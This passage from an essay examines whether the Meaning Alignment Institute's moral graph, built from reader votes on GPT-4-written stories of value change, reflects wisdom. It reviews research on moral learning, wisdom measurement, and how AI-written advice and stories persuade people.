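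Learning what an action does is different from deciding how much its effects matter. Neuroscience News' *Juggling Morality While We Learn* describes an experiment in which participants learned by trial and error which choices earned them money and which gave another person electric shocks. Participants tracked the money and the shocks separately and differed widely in how much weight they gave to each, so two people could learn the same facts and still choose differently.

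### Rules, trade-offs and consistency

People also learn morality by working out what rules others are following. They are surprisingly ready to conclude that a rule forbids causing harm but not allowing it. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, explain this with the "size principle", by which examples that fit both a narrow rule and a broad one support the narrow rule more strongly.

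Suppose a girl has seen adults tell off one child for hitting, another for tripping someone up and a third for throwing a stone. A narrow rule against hurting people covers, say, ten kinds of behaviour, while a broad rule that also forbids letting people get hurt covers twenty. If the adults' examples are a random sample of what the rule forbids, each example has a probability of 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/20 under the broad one. The probabilities of all three are then 1/1,000 and 1/8,000. If she initially thought the two rules equally likely, she should now be 89% confident in the narrow one.

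*Learning social rules*, a 2016 blog post on these experiments, reports that participants who saw examples of people causing harm applied the rule to other harmful actions, but not to failures to prevent harm. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that one example was enough. In the girl's case, a single example would favour the narrow rule by only two to one, so participants probably already expected rules to be about actions. Ayars and Nichols suggest that this expectation need not be innate, because most of the rules people learn are about actions, and they come to expect the same of new ones.

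A child who reasons well from adults' corrections could still learn the wrong rule. Adults easily see a child throw a stone, but they rarely notice when a child could have fetched help and didn't. If they correct only what they see, those corrections aren't a random sample of wrongdoing, and the child will learn a narrower rule than they intended.

People can also infer how much others care about different people. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) models this as inferring the trade-offs behind what people do. Suppose an aunt gives up £10 so that a stranger gets £30, but won't give up £10 for the stranger to get £15. A simple reading is that she values a pound for the stranger at between a third and two thirds of a pound for herself. The model's learners then adjust their own trade-offs, partly to match other people's and partly to fit what they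 already care about. Whom they choose to match matters a great deal. The discipline story gives readers little evidence of this kind, because its narrator never gives anything up for anyone.

People can also start to learn when their own judgments conflict. The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar describe in *Moral Reasoning on the Ground* (2012) how people change their minds when they notice that they have treated similar cases differently. For example, a father lets his daughter quit piano because she hates it, but makes his son keep playing football. If she points this out, he has to find a relevant difference or change his mind about one of the children.

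Railton polled his ethics students about self-driving cars. Of 33 students, 82% said a car should swerve to avoid five pedestrians even if swerving killed one person on a side path. But when swerving would kill the car's passenger, only 38% of 37 students said it should swerve. At the next class, he asked whose point of view they had imagined, and 66% said they had pictured themselves inside the car. After seeing that result, 57% said the car should swerve and kill its passenger, and 63% said so a week later.

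These polls were small and informal, with no comparison group, and the students saw one another's answers. Still, they are an example of people noticing a bias without anyone telling them what to conclude. The students could also have removed the inconsistency by deciding that the car should never swerve, so the need for consistency doesn't determine which judgment should change.

Sometimes people don't have to revise their judgments, because the cases really differ. Of 44 students, 41% thought they should push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five others. But when Railton asked how they would feel about a friend who had done it, none said they would trust the friend more, and 78% said they would trust the friend less. Railton suggests that the common reluctance to push reflects what the act reveals about a person, which a count of deaths leaves out.

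### What happens when people see the consequences

*Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) reports the most direct experiments on learning from moral choices. Across four experiments, 2,328 people each faced 13 dilemmas in which a moral rule favored one option and a simple weighing of costs and benefits favored the other. After each choice, they read about the outcome.

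In one dilemma, a ferry is sinking and a man has frozen on the rope ladder that everyone below him needs. Participants decided whether to push him off. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two conditions, which determined how every story ended. In the first, weighing costs and benefits always worked. If you pushed the man, the others escaped, and if you didn't, they all drowned. In the second, following the rule always worked. If you left the man alone, he soon fell on his own and the others climbed out, but if you pushed him, his foot caught the ladder and brought it down, and everyone died.

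In five of the dilemmas, following the rule meant taking an action, such as quitting a job that involved experiments on animals, rather than doing nothing. This let the researchers tell whether people were learning to weigh costs and benefits or just to intervene more often.

In the first experiment, with 387 people, the share choosing the cost-benefit option rose from 52% to 68% over the 13 dilemmas when that option worked, and fell from 56% to 44% when following the rule worked. Afterwards, the first group was also more willing than the second to endorse harming some people to help others, by 0.56 standard deviations, a moderate effect.

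The second experiment, with 380 people, added a decision about real money. Participants divided £200 between a charity that promotes infecting healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine research and one that funds conventional medical research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's decision. Those who had seen cost-benefit reasoning succeed gave the first charity £97.70 on average, and the others gave it £86.73. The difference was small and only just statistically significant. In the third experiment, with 834 people and three donation decisions, the researchers couldn't detect an overall effect on donations, although moral attitudes still differed.

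However, the effect was clearer among people whose choices suggested that they had learned a general strategy, and not just whether to act. In the fourth experiment, with 727 people, the researchers tested only this group's attitudes and donations, in what looked like an unrelated study by a different team. The effects were still there about two hours later on average, but nobody knows whether they would last a month.

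More people learned a general strategy when weighing costs and benefits worked than when following moral rules did. In the second experiment, the researchers used models to estimate the shares at 89% and 28%, respectively. Maier and colleagues suggest that this is because "weigh the costs and benefits" is a single strategy, whereas the dilemmas involved many different rules, so learning "tell the truth" in one dilemma doesn't help with the one about the man on the ladder.

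These experiments give some evidence that learning what works can change what people care about. The feedback was about results, but people's attitudes to harming some people to help others changed too. One reason for caution in applying this to the moral graph is that seeing the outcomes changed people's choices more consistently than their ratings of what was morally right. The ratings showed an effect when the researchers combined the experiments, but not in every experiment. An edge in the graph depends on what people call wise, which may lag behind what they have learned to do.

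Second, the researchers decided for each group whether following rules or weighing costs and benefits would lead to better outcomes. The two groups read the same dilemmas and moved in opposite directions, and both were responding sensibly to what they saw. Maier and colleagues say they don't know which approach works better in real life, and that there is probably no general answer.

### Learning the wrong lesson well

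Railton argues that moral learning can be reliable because it uses the same abilities as all other learning. A baby depends on other people, so it has to predict their behaviour, which is easier if it understands their point of view. An adult who favours the baby today may favour someone else tomorrow, so noticing favouritism is useful even to a baby who benefits from it.

In research with children, babies at eight months already prefer a puppet that hinders a troublemaker to one that helps it. By three or four, children in many cultures treat hurting someone as more serious than breaking a social rule, and they resist harming others even when an adult makes a new rule telling them to. Few parents teach that distinction deliberately. From about the age of six, some children stop eating meat because they don't want animals to suffer. Everyone else in their family eats it, so they can't just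 be copying the people around them.

This is good evidence that people can learn some morality for themselves. It doesn't show that they usually learn the right things, and Railton accepts that learning is only as good as the experience it draws on. By around six, children have absorbed their society's prejudices about which groups are superior, and children from the groups it looks down on often share those prejudices. They have correctly learned which groups have high status, but may conclude that those groups deserve it.

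People can learn arbitrary lessons too. In the two experiments in *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’*, participants made moral decisions and received corrections based on rules the researchers had invented. They learned the rules within 30 trials and kept using them after the corrections stopped.

People get less careful feedback in ordinary life than in an experiment. Maier and colleagues expect learning to help when feedback is frequent, prompt and accurate. A parent can see tonight whether the homework is finished, but may wait twenty years to see whether their son still likes learning. This feedback would favour discipline even if curiosity were better in the long run. The parent also never sees how the other approach would have turned out.

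Powerful people can also distort the feedback, because a punishment is evidence only of what the punisher dislikes, whereas a victim's tears are evidence of harm. A girl who loses her break for telling her teacher that a rule is unfair may learn to keep quiet. If the whole class is punished in the same way, they will all agree on that lesson, even if the rule is unfair.

Even with accurate feedback, people learn only from what they notice. UC Irvine's *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions* (2026), a summary of a talk by Lieder, says that people who notice how their past actions affected distant strangers learn to consider strangers more, while people who notice mainly the effects on their own group become more tribal. Guided reflection on the most important consequences of a past decision reduces this bias.

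This complicates a method that defines values as what people attend to. A parent who values discipline looks for a sense of achievement after hard work, and one who values curiosity looks for moments when the child's eyes light up. Both will probably find what they are looking for, and each may take it as proof that their value works.

Railton's remedy is wider experience. He says prejudice falls most reliably when members of different groups work together towards a shared goal and take one another's perspective. He cites the rapid change in attitudes to gay people after more of them came out and others realised they had been working and living alongside them. Changes in the law and on television may have helped too, and the first people to come out suffered greatly for it. Railton also recommends that people discuss their moral intuitions and where they came from. Moral graph elicitation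 collects judgments from people with very different lives, but its raters never talked to one another.

### Reading about an experience

The trial's raters only read about changes of values, but people learn a lot secondhand. Cushman reviews evidence that watching others and listening to their advice can both train people's habits. People also learn from hearing what they would have won if they had chosen differently. Crockett cites a study in which learning habits by observation and learning them from experience involved similar brain structures.

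Maier and colleagues' participants also learned at second hand, since the sinking ferry was hypothetical. The researchers think the closest everyday equivalent to their experiment is learning from stories, such as *Les Misérables*. Participants learned more about general strategies when the outcomes seemed plausible and stirred their emotions.

But those participants had to make 13 choices, each before they saw the outcome. Raters in the trial made no choices of their own, and they learned from each story how the change had worked out. The experiment with the fake gun suggests that people who only watched the pretend harm showed no more aversion than people who saw nothing harmful.

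We therefore have good evidence that people can learn from accounts of other people's experiences, but not that they can judge a change of values as well as someone who has been through it. The trial gives weak evidence that experience matters, because a value common among women who had considered an abortion ranked highest. To test this properly, researchers would have to compare how raters with and without the relevant experience judge the same stories.

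Being a parent wouldn't be enough experience for the discipline story. Experienced raters should have tried both approaches with a child of about ten, and some should have tried curiosity and given up on it. Otherwise, the study would mostly recruit people for whom curiosity worked.

Parents who choose an approach may also have differed from other parents before they tried it. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking volunteers to spend a month on each approach, in random order. A second group of parents would read those families' diaries, and a third would read only the usual hundred-word story. If the diary readers judged new stories much as the volunteers did, reading a fuller account might be a good substitute for experience.

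Such a study would need far more raters per story than the trial had. Suppose 80% of experienced parents would call the narrator wiser, compared with 65% of the others. Researchers would need about 140 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

A difference between the groups still wouldn't show who was right, since parents may defend whatever they spent a month doing. So the new stories should come from real families, and the researchers should ask both the parents and the children how the family was doing a year later. This would identify raters who approved of a change that everyone in the family later regretted, though it wouldn't prove which value was wiser.

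## Can ordinary people recognise wisdom?

The trial's participants had no training and no definition of wisdom, so an arrow means little unless people can recognise wisdom when they read about it. They might be able to do so without being wise themselves, just as many people who can't sing can hear when someone else is out of tune. To find out how well people recognise wisdom, researchers need a separate measure of it to compare people's judgments with.

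### How psychologists score wisdom

In the 1980s, researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin began to study wisdom as a form of expertise. Baltes and Staudinger (2000) define it in *Wisdom* as expert knowledge about "the fundamental pragmatics of life", which includes how to live and what gives life meaning.

*Manual for the Assessment of Wisdom-Related Knowledge* (Staudinger, Smith and Baltes, 1994) details the Berlin paradigm, in which people think aloud about a fictional person's problem. They first practise saying everything that goes through their heads by multiplying 24 by 36 and naming 20 animals. One of the problems is about Joyce, a 60-year-old widow who has just opened her own business when she hears that her son has been left with two small children. She could give up the business and live with him, or help him pay for childcare. Participants say what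 she should do and consider over the next two to five years, and what else they would need to know.

Raters then score each transcript from 1 to 7 on five criteria:

- **Factual knowledge about life**, such as how tiring small children are for a 60-year-old.
- **Knowledge of how to deal with problems**, such as trying an arrangement for three months before selling the business.
- **Understanding of context and time of life**. The children will soon be at school, and Joyce may not get another chance to run a business.
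- **Awareness that people's values and goals differ**. Joyce may care more about her work than another grandmother would.
- **Awareness of uncertainty**. Nobody knows whether the business will survive or the son will find a new partner.

A response counts as wise only if it scores high on all five criteria, which is rare. In *Wisdom-related knowledge*, an early study of 60 adults aged 25 to 81, trained raters judged 5% of responses wise, and these came equally from the young, middle-aged and older groups.

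The fourth criterion doesn't quite fit the moral graph. A Berlin rater would probably give credit to a narrator who concluded that curiosity suits some people and discipline suits others. But the story wouldn't produce an arrow unless someone also worked out which contexts suit which value.

The psychologist Igor Grossmann studies wisdom by looking at how people reason about conflicts with those around them. What he calls "wise reasoning" has four main parts: recognising the limits of one's own knowledge (intellectual humility), recognising that circumstances change, considering other people's perspectives, and looking for a compromise. The Situated Wise Reasoning Scale adds a fifth, which is seeing the conflict as an outsider would. *Awe and Wise Reasoning* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used this scale. Participants recalled a conflict and rated how useful each of 21 strategies would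 be, from 1 to 5. One of the strategies was "Carefully examine whether one's view of the situation may be wrong".

The scale's reliability is good when measured by internal consistency, which approaches 1 when people who score high on some items also score high on the rest. This figure was above 0.90 when the scale's developers tested it, and between 0.77 and 0.95 in Cheng and colleagues' samples. It is high partly because the scale has 21 items. With that many, a figure of 0.90 requires an average correlation between items of only 0.30, so any one item is a poor guide to how wisely somebody reasons. The scale is less reliable over time. When people took the test again over a two-year interval, their two scores correlated at 0.48, which suggests that wise reasoning varies a good deal with time and situation.

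Scores on the scale correlate with other measures of wisdom at only 0.19 to 0.39. Even at 0.39, two measures share only about 15% of their variation. So there is no single accepted test of wisdom to check the trial's participants against, and someone who agreed well with one test might agree poorly with another.

### Whom people call wise

Baltes, Staudinger and two colleagues tested lay judgment in *People nominated as wise* (1995) by giving the Berlin problems to people with a reputation for wisdom. The nominees scored at least as well as clinical psychologists, who had been the best performers in earlier studies. This is good evidence that a reputation for wisdom reflects something real. However, people who nominate someone as wise can draw on years of that person's conduct, while the trial's participants had a hundred words about a stranger.

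People also picture more than one kind of wise person. Weststrate, Ferrari and Ardelt (2016) studied historical figures whom people consider wise and found three types: practical, philosophical and benevolent. A participant who reads "wiser" and thinks of a shrewd statesman may judge a story differently from one who thinks of a saint.

Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues (2024) ran the largest study of how people perceive wisdom, *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents*. They recruited about 2,700 people in 16 samples, from students in Canada to Meitei villagers in India, and grouped them into eight cultural regions. Participants compared ten people who each faced a hard choice with no clear right answer. The ten were a scientist, a doctor, a teacher, a politician, a religious person, a fair person, people aged 12, 45 and 75, and the participant themselves.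 In each comparison, participants said which person was more likely to do each of 19 things, such as "think logically" or "care for others' feelings". Then they rated how wise each person was.

Two dimensions accounted for most of the pattern in every region. Rudnev and colleagues call the first "reflective orientation", which covers thinking before acting, thinking logically and in many ways, controlling emotions and applying past experience. The second, "socio-emotional awareness", covers humility, care for other people's feelings and attention to their perspectives. The regions agreed closely about which of the ten people were more reflective (average correlation 0.97). They agreed less, though still strongly, about who was more socially and emotionally aware (0.81).

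Both qualities correlated with higher ratings of wisdom, but reflection correlated more strongly (0.47, against 0.23). When two people seemed equally reflective, participants tended to rate the more caring one as slightly less wise, unless both were very reflective. For example, they rated the scientist wiser than the teacher, though they saw the two as about equally reflective and the teacher as more caring.

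So people in very different places seem to mean something similar by "wise", which is encouraging for a method that relies on the word. But their agreement doesn't show that they judge wisdom accurately. The scientist and the teacher were imaginary people described in one line, so no one could be right or wrong about them, and participants must have relied on stereotypes. Rudnev and colleagues note that participants consistently rated people with higher social status as more reflective, and women as very slightly less reflective than men. The two dimensions also correlated at 0.69, partly because raters who are impressed by someone in one way tend to rate that person highly on everything. The samples weren't representative of their countries either, and several consisted of university students.

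This is a particular problem for transition stories. The narrator looks back on experience, notices a change and calmly explains what they learned from it, which closely matches reflective orientation. The narrator would look just as reflective after moving from curiosity to discipline. Readers may say "wiser" because the narrator talks the way they expect a wise person to talk, whatever value the narrator ends up with.

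If readers also rank reflection above care in the way Rudnev and colleagues found, the graph might slightly favour values such as weighing up evidence over ones such as comforting someone. An easy check would be to have people label each card as mainly reflective or mainly caring, then see whether the trial's arrows favour the reflective ones.

### Other people's problems and one's own

King Solomon was famous for his advice to others but made a mess of his own affairs. Grossmann and Kross (2014), in *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, tested whether people in general reason more wisely about others' problems than about their own. They asked 104 students in relationships to imagine either that their partner had been unfaithful or that a close friend's partner had. The students then rated how important it was to get more information or look for a compromise, and how much they had considered the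 perspectives of the others involved. They also listed ways things might turn out. Those who thought about a friend scored more than one standard deviation higher, a very large effect.

Grossmann and Kross repeated the experiment with 120 students, and then with 469 adults, using a story about betrayal by a friend or relative. Whether people thought about their own problem or someone else's explained 25% of the variation in scores in the first experiment, 12% in the second and 5% in the third. The gap between the two was the same for people aged 60 to 80 as for people aged 20 to 40, and it mostly disappeared when people thought about their own problem in the third person, using their own name instead of "I".

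Later research has found a smaller effect. Lin, Zheng and Wang (2023), in *Do bystanders always see more than the players*, combined 20 samples from six papers and found an average difference of 0.32 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.42. If you picked at random one person thinking about a friend's conflict and one thinking about their own, the first would score higher about 59% of the time. The average difference was 0.48 in smaller samples and 0.22 in larger ones. This pattern often means that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished, but Lin and colleagues didn't test for that.

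In the newest experiments, by Cheng and colleagues, Americans scored slightly higher for a friend's conflict than for their own. Chinese participants did so only after recalling an experience of awe, such as seeing a magnificent landscape.

| Participants | Own conflict | Friend's conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Americans, first study | 3.58 | 3.74 |
| Americans, second study | 3.55 | 3.80 |
| Chinese, first study | 3.92 | 3.97 |
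| Chinese, second study | 4.00 | 4.03 |
| Chinese, third study, after recalling an ordinary day | 4.05 | 4.02 |
| Chinese, third study, after recalling awe | 3.97 | 4.16 |

These scores don't show that the paradox is weaker in China. The first study compared the two countries directly, and the difference between the American and Chinese gaps was small enough to be due to chance.

People probably reason a little better about others' problems than about their own, an effect called Solomon's paradox. This gives some support to the trial's choice to ask about a stranger's values instead of the participant's own. Grossmann and Kross also mention earlier evidence that older adults reason more wisely than younger ones about strangers' conflicts, so it would be worth checking whether older participants judged the stories differently.

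But the support is limited, because in these experiments the other person was a friend or relative whom participants knew well. People in the trial also received the stories closest to their own values, so someone who has raised three children on discipline may well read a story about giving up discipline as a comment on their own life.

A higher score also doesn't always mean a better judgment. One statement in the second experiment was that a person in this situation should generally put the relationship's well-being above their own interests. People who disagreed lost points, but they might have been right to disagree if their partner had just slept with a close friend of theirs. The experiments measure whether people use certain strategies, most of which are usually sensible, and not whether they reach the right answer.

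Intellectual humility would even count against an arrow. A humble reader of the discipline story might want to know whether the narrator kept up the astronomy, or what happened to the tasks the old routines covered. Grossmann and Kross reward this when they ask how important it is to have more information. In the trial, that reader would probably have answered "not sure", and with about 15 judgments per arrow, a few such answers could prevent a majority.

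### Wisdom or good prose?

GPT-4 wrote the transition stories, and it writes fluently, so readers might mistake good prose for wisdom. Research on moral advice from AI systems suggests that this risk is real, but its size is unclear.

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues showed a representative sample of 299 Americans pairs of short explanations of why an action was or wasn't wrong. University students had written one explanation in each pair, and GPT-4 had written the other. Participants didn't know this when they rated GPT-4's explanations higher on almost every measure. Afterwards, they could often tell which explanations were GPT-4's, and PsyPost's *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds* reports that they mostly went by word choice and length. A published reply, *Stylistic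 Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, argues that participants also preferred GPT-4's explanations because of their style.

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 of these dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. Nuance was the only quality on which the two did not differ significantly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should treat such findings with some scepticism because the column's questions are so difficult. Since nobody has a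 list of correct answers to these questions, the ratings can't establish whether the advice people thought better was right.

To separate quality from style, *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. The study used 20 dilemmas that the newspaper had published after the model's release, so GPT-4's training data couldn't have included his answers. Asked to choose the more useful advice without knowing who wrote it, members of the public chose GPT-4's 60% of the time, business students 51%, and a panel of academics and clergy 56%. So the public's preference doesn't disappear when the styles are similar, although one example may not remove every difference in style.

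The experts' result is the most relevant one because it might show whether training in ethics helps people see through fluent advice. But only 11 experts made these choices, so the result is compatible with experts choosing GPT-4 anywhere from about a third to three quarters of the time. It therefore can't show whether they judge differently from everyone else.

People also care who gives the advice. In a second experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues found that 73% preferred a human adviser before they saw any advice. Among people who read both pieces of advice with the authors' names attached, 53% preferred the human's, compared with 46% among those who read them without the names. *A moral Turing test* (2026) reports that people agreed more with moral justifications they believed a human had written, whoever had actually written them. In more complex dilemmas, however, participants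 leaned towards the AI's judgments. The trial's questions were among the most complex moral questions.

This doesn't prove that readers confuse eloquence with wisdom, since GPT-4's advice may have been good. But readers can check advice against their own experience, whereas they have nothing to check a transition story written by GPT-4 against, because it reports how a change turned out for a narrator who doesn't exist. Kasat, Singh and colleagues suggest in *Reasoning or Rhetoric* that training may teach language models to produce text that resembles mature moral judgment without any moral development behind it. That is certainly true of a story in which GPT-4 describes years of growth that never happened.

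The same model wrote all the stories, so its fluency probably didn't favour one arrow over another. It more likely raised the number of "yes" answers to every story, which would make the participants' high agreement less impressive. Experiments on persuasion would have to test whether different wording could have changed their answers.

### From people and advice to pairs of values

Psychologists have asked people to rate the wisdom of people, reasoning and advice, but not to judge which of two values is wiser. Someone who judges people or reasoning well might judge values poorly, because a wise person may hold some foolish values and a careful reasoner can settle on the wrong one. Still, the research gives some reason to expect that participants understood the question in broadly similar ways, and it identifies a reflective tone, high status and fluent writing as likely to mislead them.

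The most direct way to close the gap would be to have participants also read equally polished stories in which somebody's values clearly got worse. In one, for example, a veteran might explain thoughtfully why he no longer wastes his sympathy on people.

Suppose each reader has an 80% chance of calling a real gain "wiser" and a 60% chance of calling a clear loss "wiser". With 15 independent readers per story and a simple majority rule, more than 99% of the gains would get an arrow, but so would 79% of the losses. Requiring 12 votes would lower those figures to 65% of the gains and 9% of the losses. Klingefjord and colleagues could use a test like this to choose their cut-offs, instead of guessing how much agreement is enough.

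Clear cases wouldn't show how well people judge hard ones. For hard cases, researchers could borrow the Berlin approach and train a small group of raters on sample stories until they could reliably say whether the narrator still needs the old value, what the new value leaves out, and whether the story gives any evidence for its conclusion. The raters would then judge the trial's stories without seeing the participants' answers. If the raters and participants mostly agreed, untrained readers would probably be good enough. If they disagreed, the raters' notes would help explain why, although the training might have taught the raters the researchers' opinions.

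In a third test, which wouldn't need any stories, researchers could give participants the problem about Joyce before interviewing them about their values, then check whether arrows tend to lead towards the values of those who answered it wisely. If 5% of people gave wise answers, a trial of 500 would include about 25 of them, or eight for each of the three questions. Getting 50 per question would mean interviewing about 3,000 people. The researchers would also have to hide who wrote each card from everyone who judged the arrows, and compare people with similar education, since those who talk well about Joyce may also write the most attractive cards.

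## Do the stories decide the answer?

GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues didn't measure how many participants would have answered differently after reading another story.

### The discipline story, line by line

In the story about discipline and curiosity, the first three of eight sentences (35 of 113 words) cover discipline. The narrator "used to believe" in it, so readers learn that the narrator gave it up before they learn why. The narrator pushes, sticks to routines and strives, and is then "exhausted and uninspired". Readers never learn what the routines were for or whether they worked.

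The fourth sentence introduces a friend and a shared interest in astronomy, the only specific details in the story. In the fifth, the narrator's eyes light up, their mind buzzes with questions and they read for hours. People don't normally see their own eyes light up, and the phrase comes from the curiosity card, where it is the first thing to look for. The discipline card's counterpart is a sense of achievement, which the narrator never reports feeling under discipline.

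The sixth sentence is "There was no need for discipline or force." This is almost the definition of a wiser value, so the narrator is asserting what participants have to judge. It also pairs discipline with force. The narrator credits curiosity in the seventh sentence and concludes in the eighth that it is more enjoyable and "sustainable". The story compares discipline at its most tiring with a hobby at its most exciting, and its evidence for "sustainable" is some hours spent on a subject the narrator already liked.

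The same formula works in reverse:

> I used to believe that curiosity was the key to learning. I started new projects whenever something excited me and waited for inspiration, but I often ended up feeling scattered and disappointed. Then a friend who was making a telescope asked me to help grind the mirror for an hour every evening. The glass slowly took its curve, and after two months we saw the rings of Saturn. Because I had a routine, I didn't need to wait until I was in the mood. I realised that discipline can lead to deeper and more lasting discovery and wonder.

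A sensible reader could say yes to both stories, since someone worn out by routines may learn something from curiosity, and someone who never finishes anything may learn something from routine. Both answers can be right because each is about one person with one problem, but it would be a mistake to turn either into an arrow marking one value as wiser than the other.

### How large could the effect be?

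People can find reasons for moral views they don't hold. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) demonstrated this effect, which they call "choice blindness", with a conjuring trick in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. When people turned the page, a lightly glued slip of paper came away from the first sheet, revealing reversed versions of some statements. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that they should be permitted to. The researchers then asked people to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which were now attached to reversed statements.

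People caught just under half of the reversals, even counting the ones they only mentioned suspecting afterwards, and 69% missed at least one of their two. They missed almost a third of the reversals even when their original answer had been a 1 or a 9. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read the explanations, and all agreed that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their own view at least once.

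If people can defend a view they rejected minutes earlier, they can probably see the sense in a stranger's change of values, whichever way it goes. But we can't tell from the experiment how many would. Its participants thought they were explaining their own answers, and the researchers prompted them with questions such as "so you do agree that...?", whereas people reading about a stranger had no earlier answer to defend.

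Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, came closer to testing a story against its reverse. They showed 1,269 people advice from ChatGPT on whether to push a man off a bridge to save five others. When the advice came with reasons, 70% of participants said pushing him was right if ChatGPT recommended it, and 27% did if ChatGPT recommended against it. Without reasons, the figures were 77% and 23%. Reversing the advice therefore changed the share who said pushing was right by about 43 percentage points with reasons and 54 without, and the reasons made no detectable difference. However, those who followed the advice found it more plausible when it came with reasons (4.31 out of 6, compared with 3.49).

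This counts against the idea that people respond mainly to the reasoning in a story. However, the researchers chose this dilemma because advice had strongly influenced people's answers to it before. ChatGPT also told people directly what was right, which the narrator of a transition story doesn't do. An estimate of 40 points or more is therefore probably too high for the trial.

Language models can also shift people's beliefs about facts in opposite directions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them a model that argued for it or against it. In an experiment with 814 participants and the standard version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points out of 100 when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued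 against it. When the researchers told the model in another experiment to use only accurate arguments, it still reduced belief by 11 points but raised it by only 4.6.

That remedy wouldn't work for transition stories. Having to stay accurate makes it harder for a model to defend a false conspiracy theory, but GPT-4 could invent a narrator who finds happiness through either discipline or curiosity without contradicting any facts. This is another reason to use real people's stories.

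For moral judgments, the evidence is thinner. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for a lower rating if theirs was above the midpoint of the nine-point scale and a higher one if it was below. High ratings fell on average from 7.5 to 7.0, and low ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4. Both changes remained two weeks later, and people found this chatbot no more convincing than one that had discussed other things. But the chatbot nearly always argued towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to move anyway when people rate something twice. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, though choosing the direction of the chatbot's argument at random would have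 been more convincing.

Stories have had less consistent effects than advice and argument. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people spend about six minutes writing, with an AI system's help, about their own lives in an imagined scenario. In one experiment, funding cuts had left them waiting 14 months to see a specialist, and in the other, hackers had attacked satellites. Compared with reading an expert's story on the same issue, this raised support for science funding by 0.16 standard deviations and support for satellite security by 0.54. The effect on science funding was close to zero among people who already knew something about the subject. Most adults know something about discipline and curiosity, so the trial's stories may have moved them less.

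In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), AI-written stories made no significant difference to people's stance on a civic issue. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports that letters about climate change increased American parents' empathy but didn't consistently change their behaviour. Stories could still affect an arrow without changing behaviour, because an arrow depends only on what people say. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that information changed people's attitudes but not their behaviour. Warning participants that AI wrote the stories probably wouldn't reduce their influence much, since *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that policy arguments were just as persuasive with such warnings.

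Some "yes" answers may be due to the question rather than the story. People tend to agree with whatever a question suggests, especially when they are unsure or want to be polite, which survey researchers call "acquiescence". "Did this person become wiser?" is easy to agree with. The four-answer version that the Meaning Alignment Institute describes should reduce the problem, because nobody has to say a bare "no".

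A simple check would be to ask half the readers whether the narrator became wiser and the other half whether the narrator became less wise. If 70% of the first group and 40% of the second said yes, at least 10% of people would apparently have agreed with both. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) similarly tries to separate a language model's moral stance from its bias towards a particular word or position.

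### When do reasons become steering?

Klingefjord and colleagues defend the stories by comparing them to deliberative democracy, in which citizens hear reasons before they vote. Without a story, participants might just choose the card they liked better. In the survey after the trial, 70% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants.

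This is a good argument for giving people reasons, but in a deliberation somebody usually speaks for the other side. Jurors who heard only the prosecution would learn a lot about the case, but they wouldn't hear the arguments against it.

Reasons are meant to change people's minds, so a change of mind alone doesn't show that people were steered. Vivid detail can be legitimate too, because it helps readers imagine a way of life they haven't tried. Stories inform people when they help them tell good changes from bad ones. That is happening if reading the stories makes people readier to approve the move to curiosity and less ready to approve the move back, but if it makes them approve whichever move they read about, the stories are steering them.

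The Meaning Alignment Institute sets a similar condition for letting AI systems extend the graph. The reasoning behind an arrow must be hard to fake, so that an AI can't make just any change of values sound good. The telescope story suggests that reasoning about discipline and curiosity may fail this condition, though only an experiment with readers could confirm it.

### Did the trial test both directions?

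Participants could answer that the narrator had become less wise, so a single story could receive votes for an arrow in either direction. The institute's October report calls the two disputed edges "bidirectional", but participants may have read stories in only one direction for each.

The small cycle that Klingefjord and colleagues found may be another clue. If it contained only two values, readers must have approved moves in both directions between them, probably after reading opposite stories. But the paper doesn't give the cycle's length, and neither account describes deliberately comparing a story with its reverse. The institute has published its data, so somebody could check whether any pair of values had stories in both directions.

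### An experiment that would decide it

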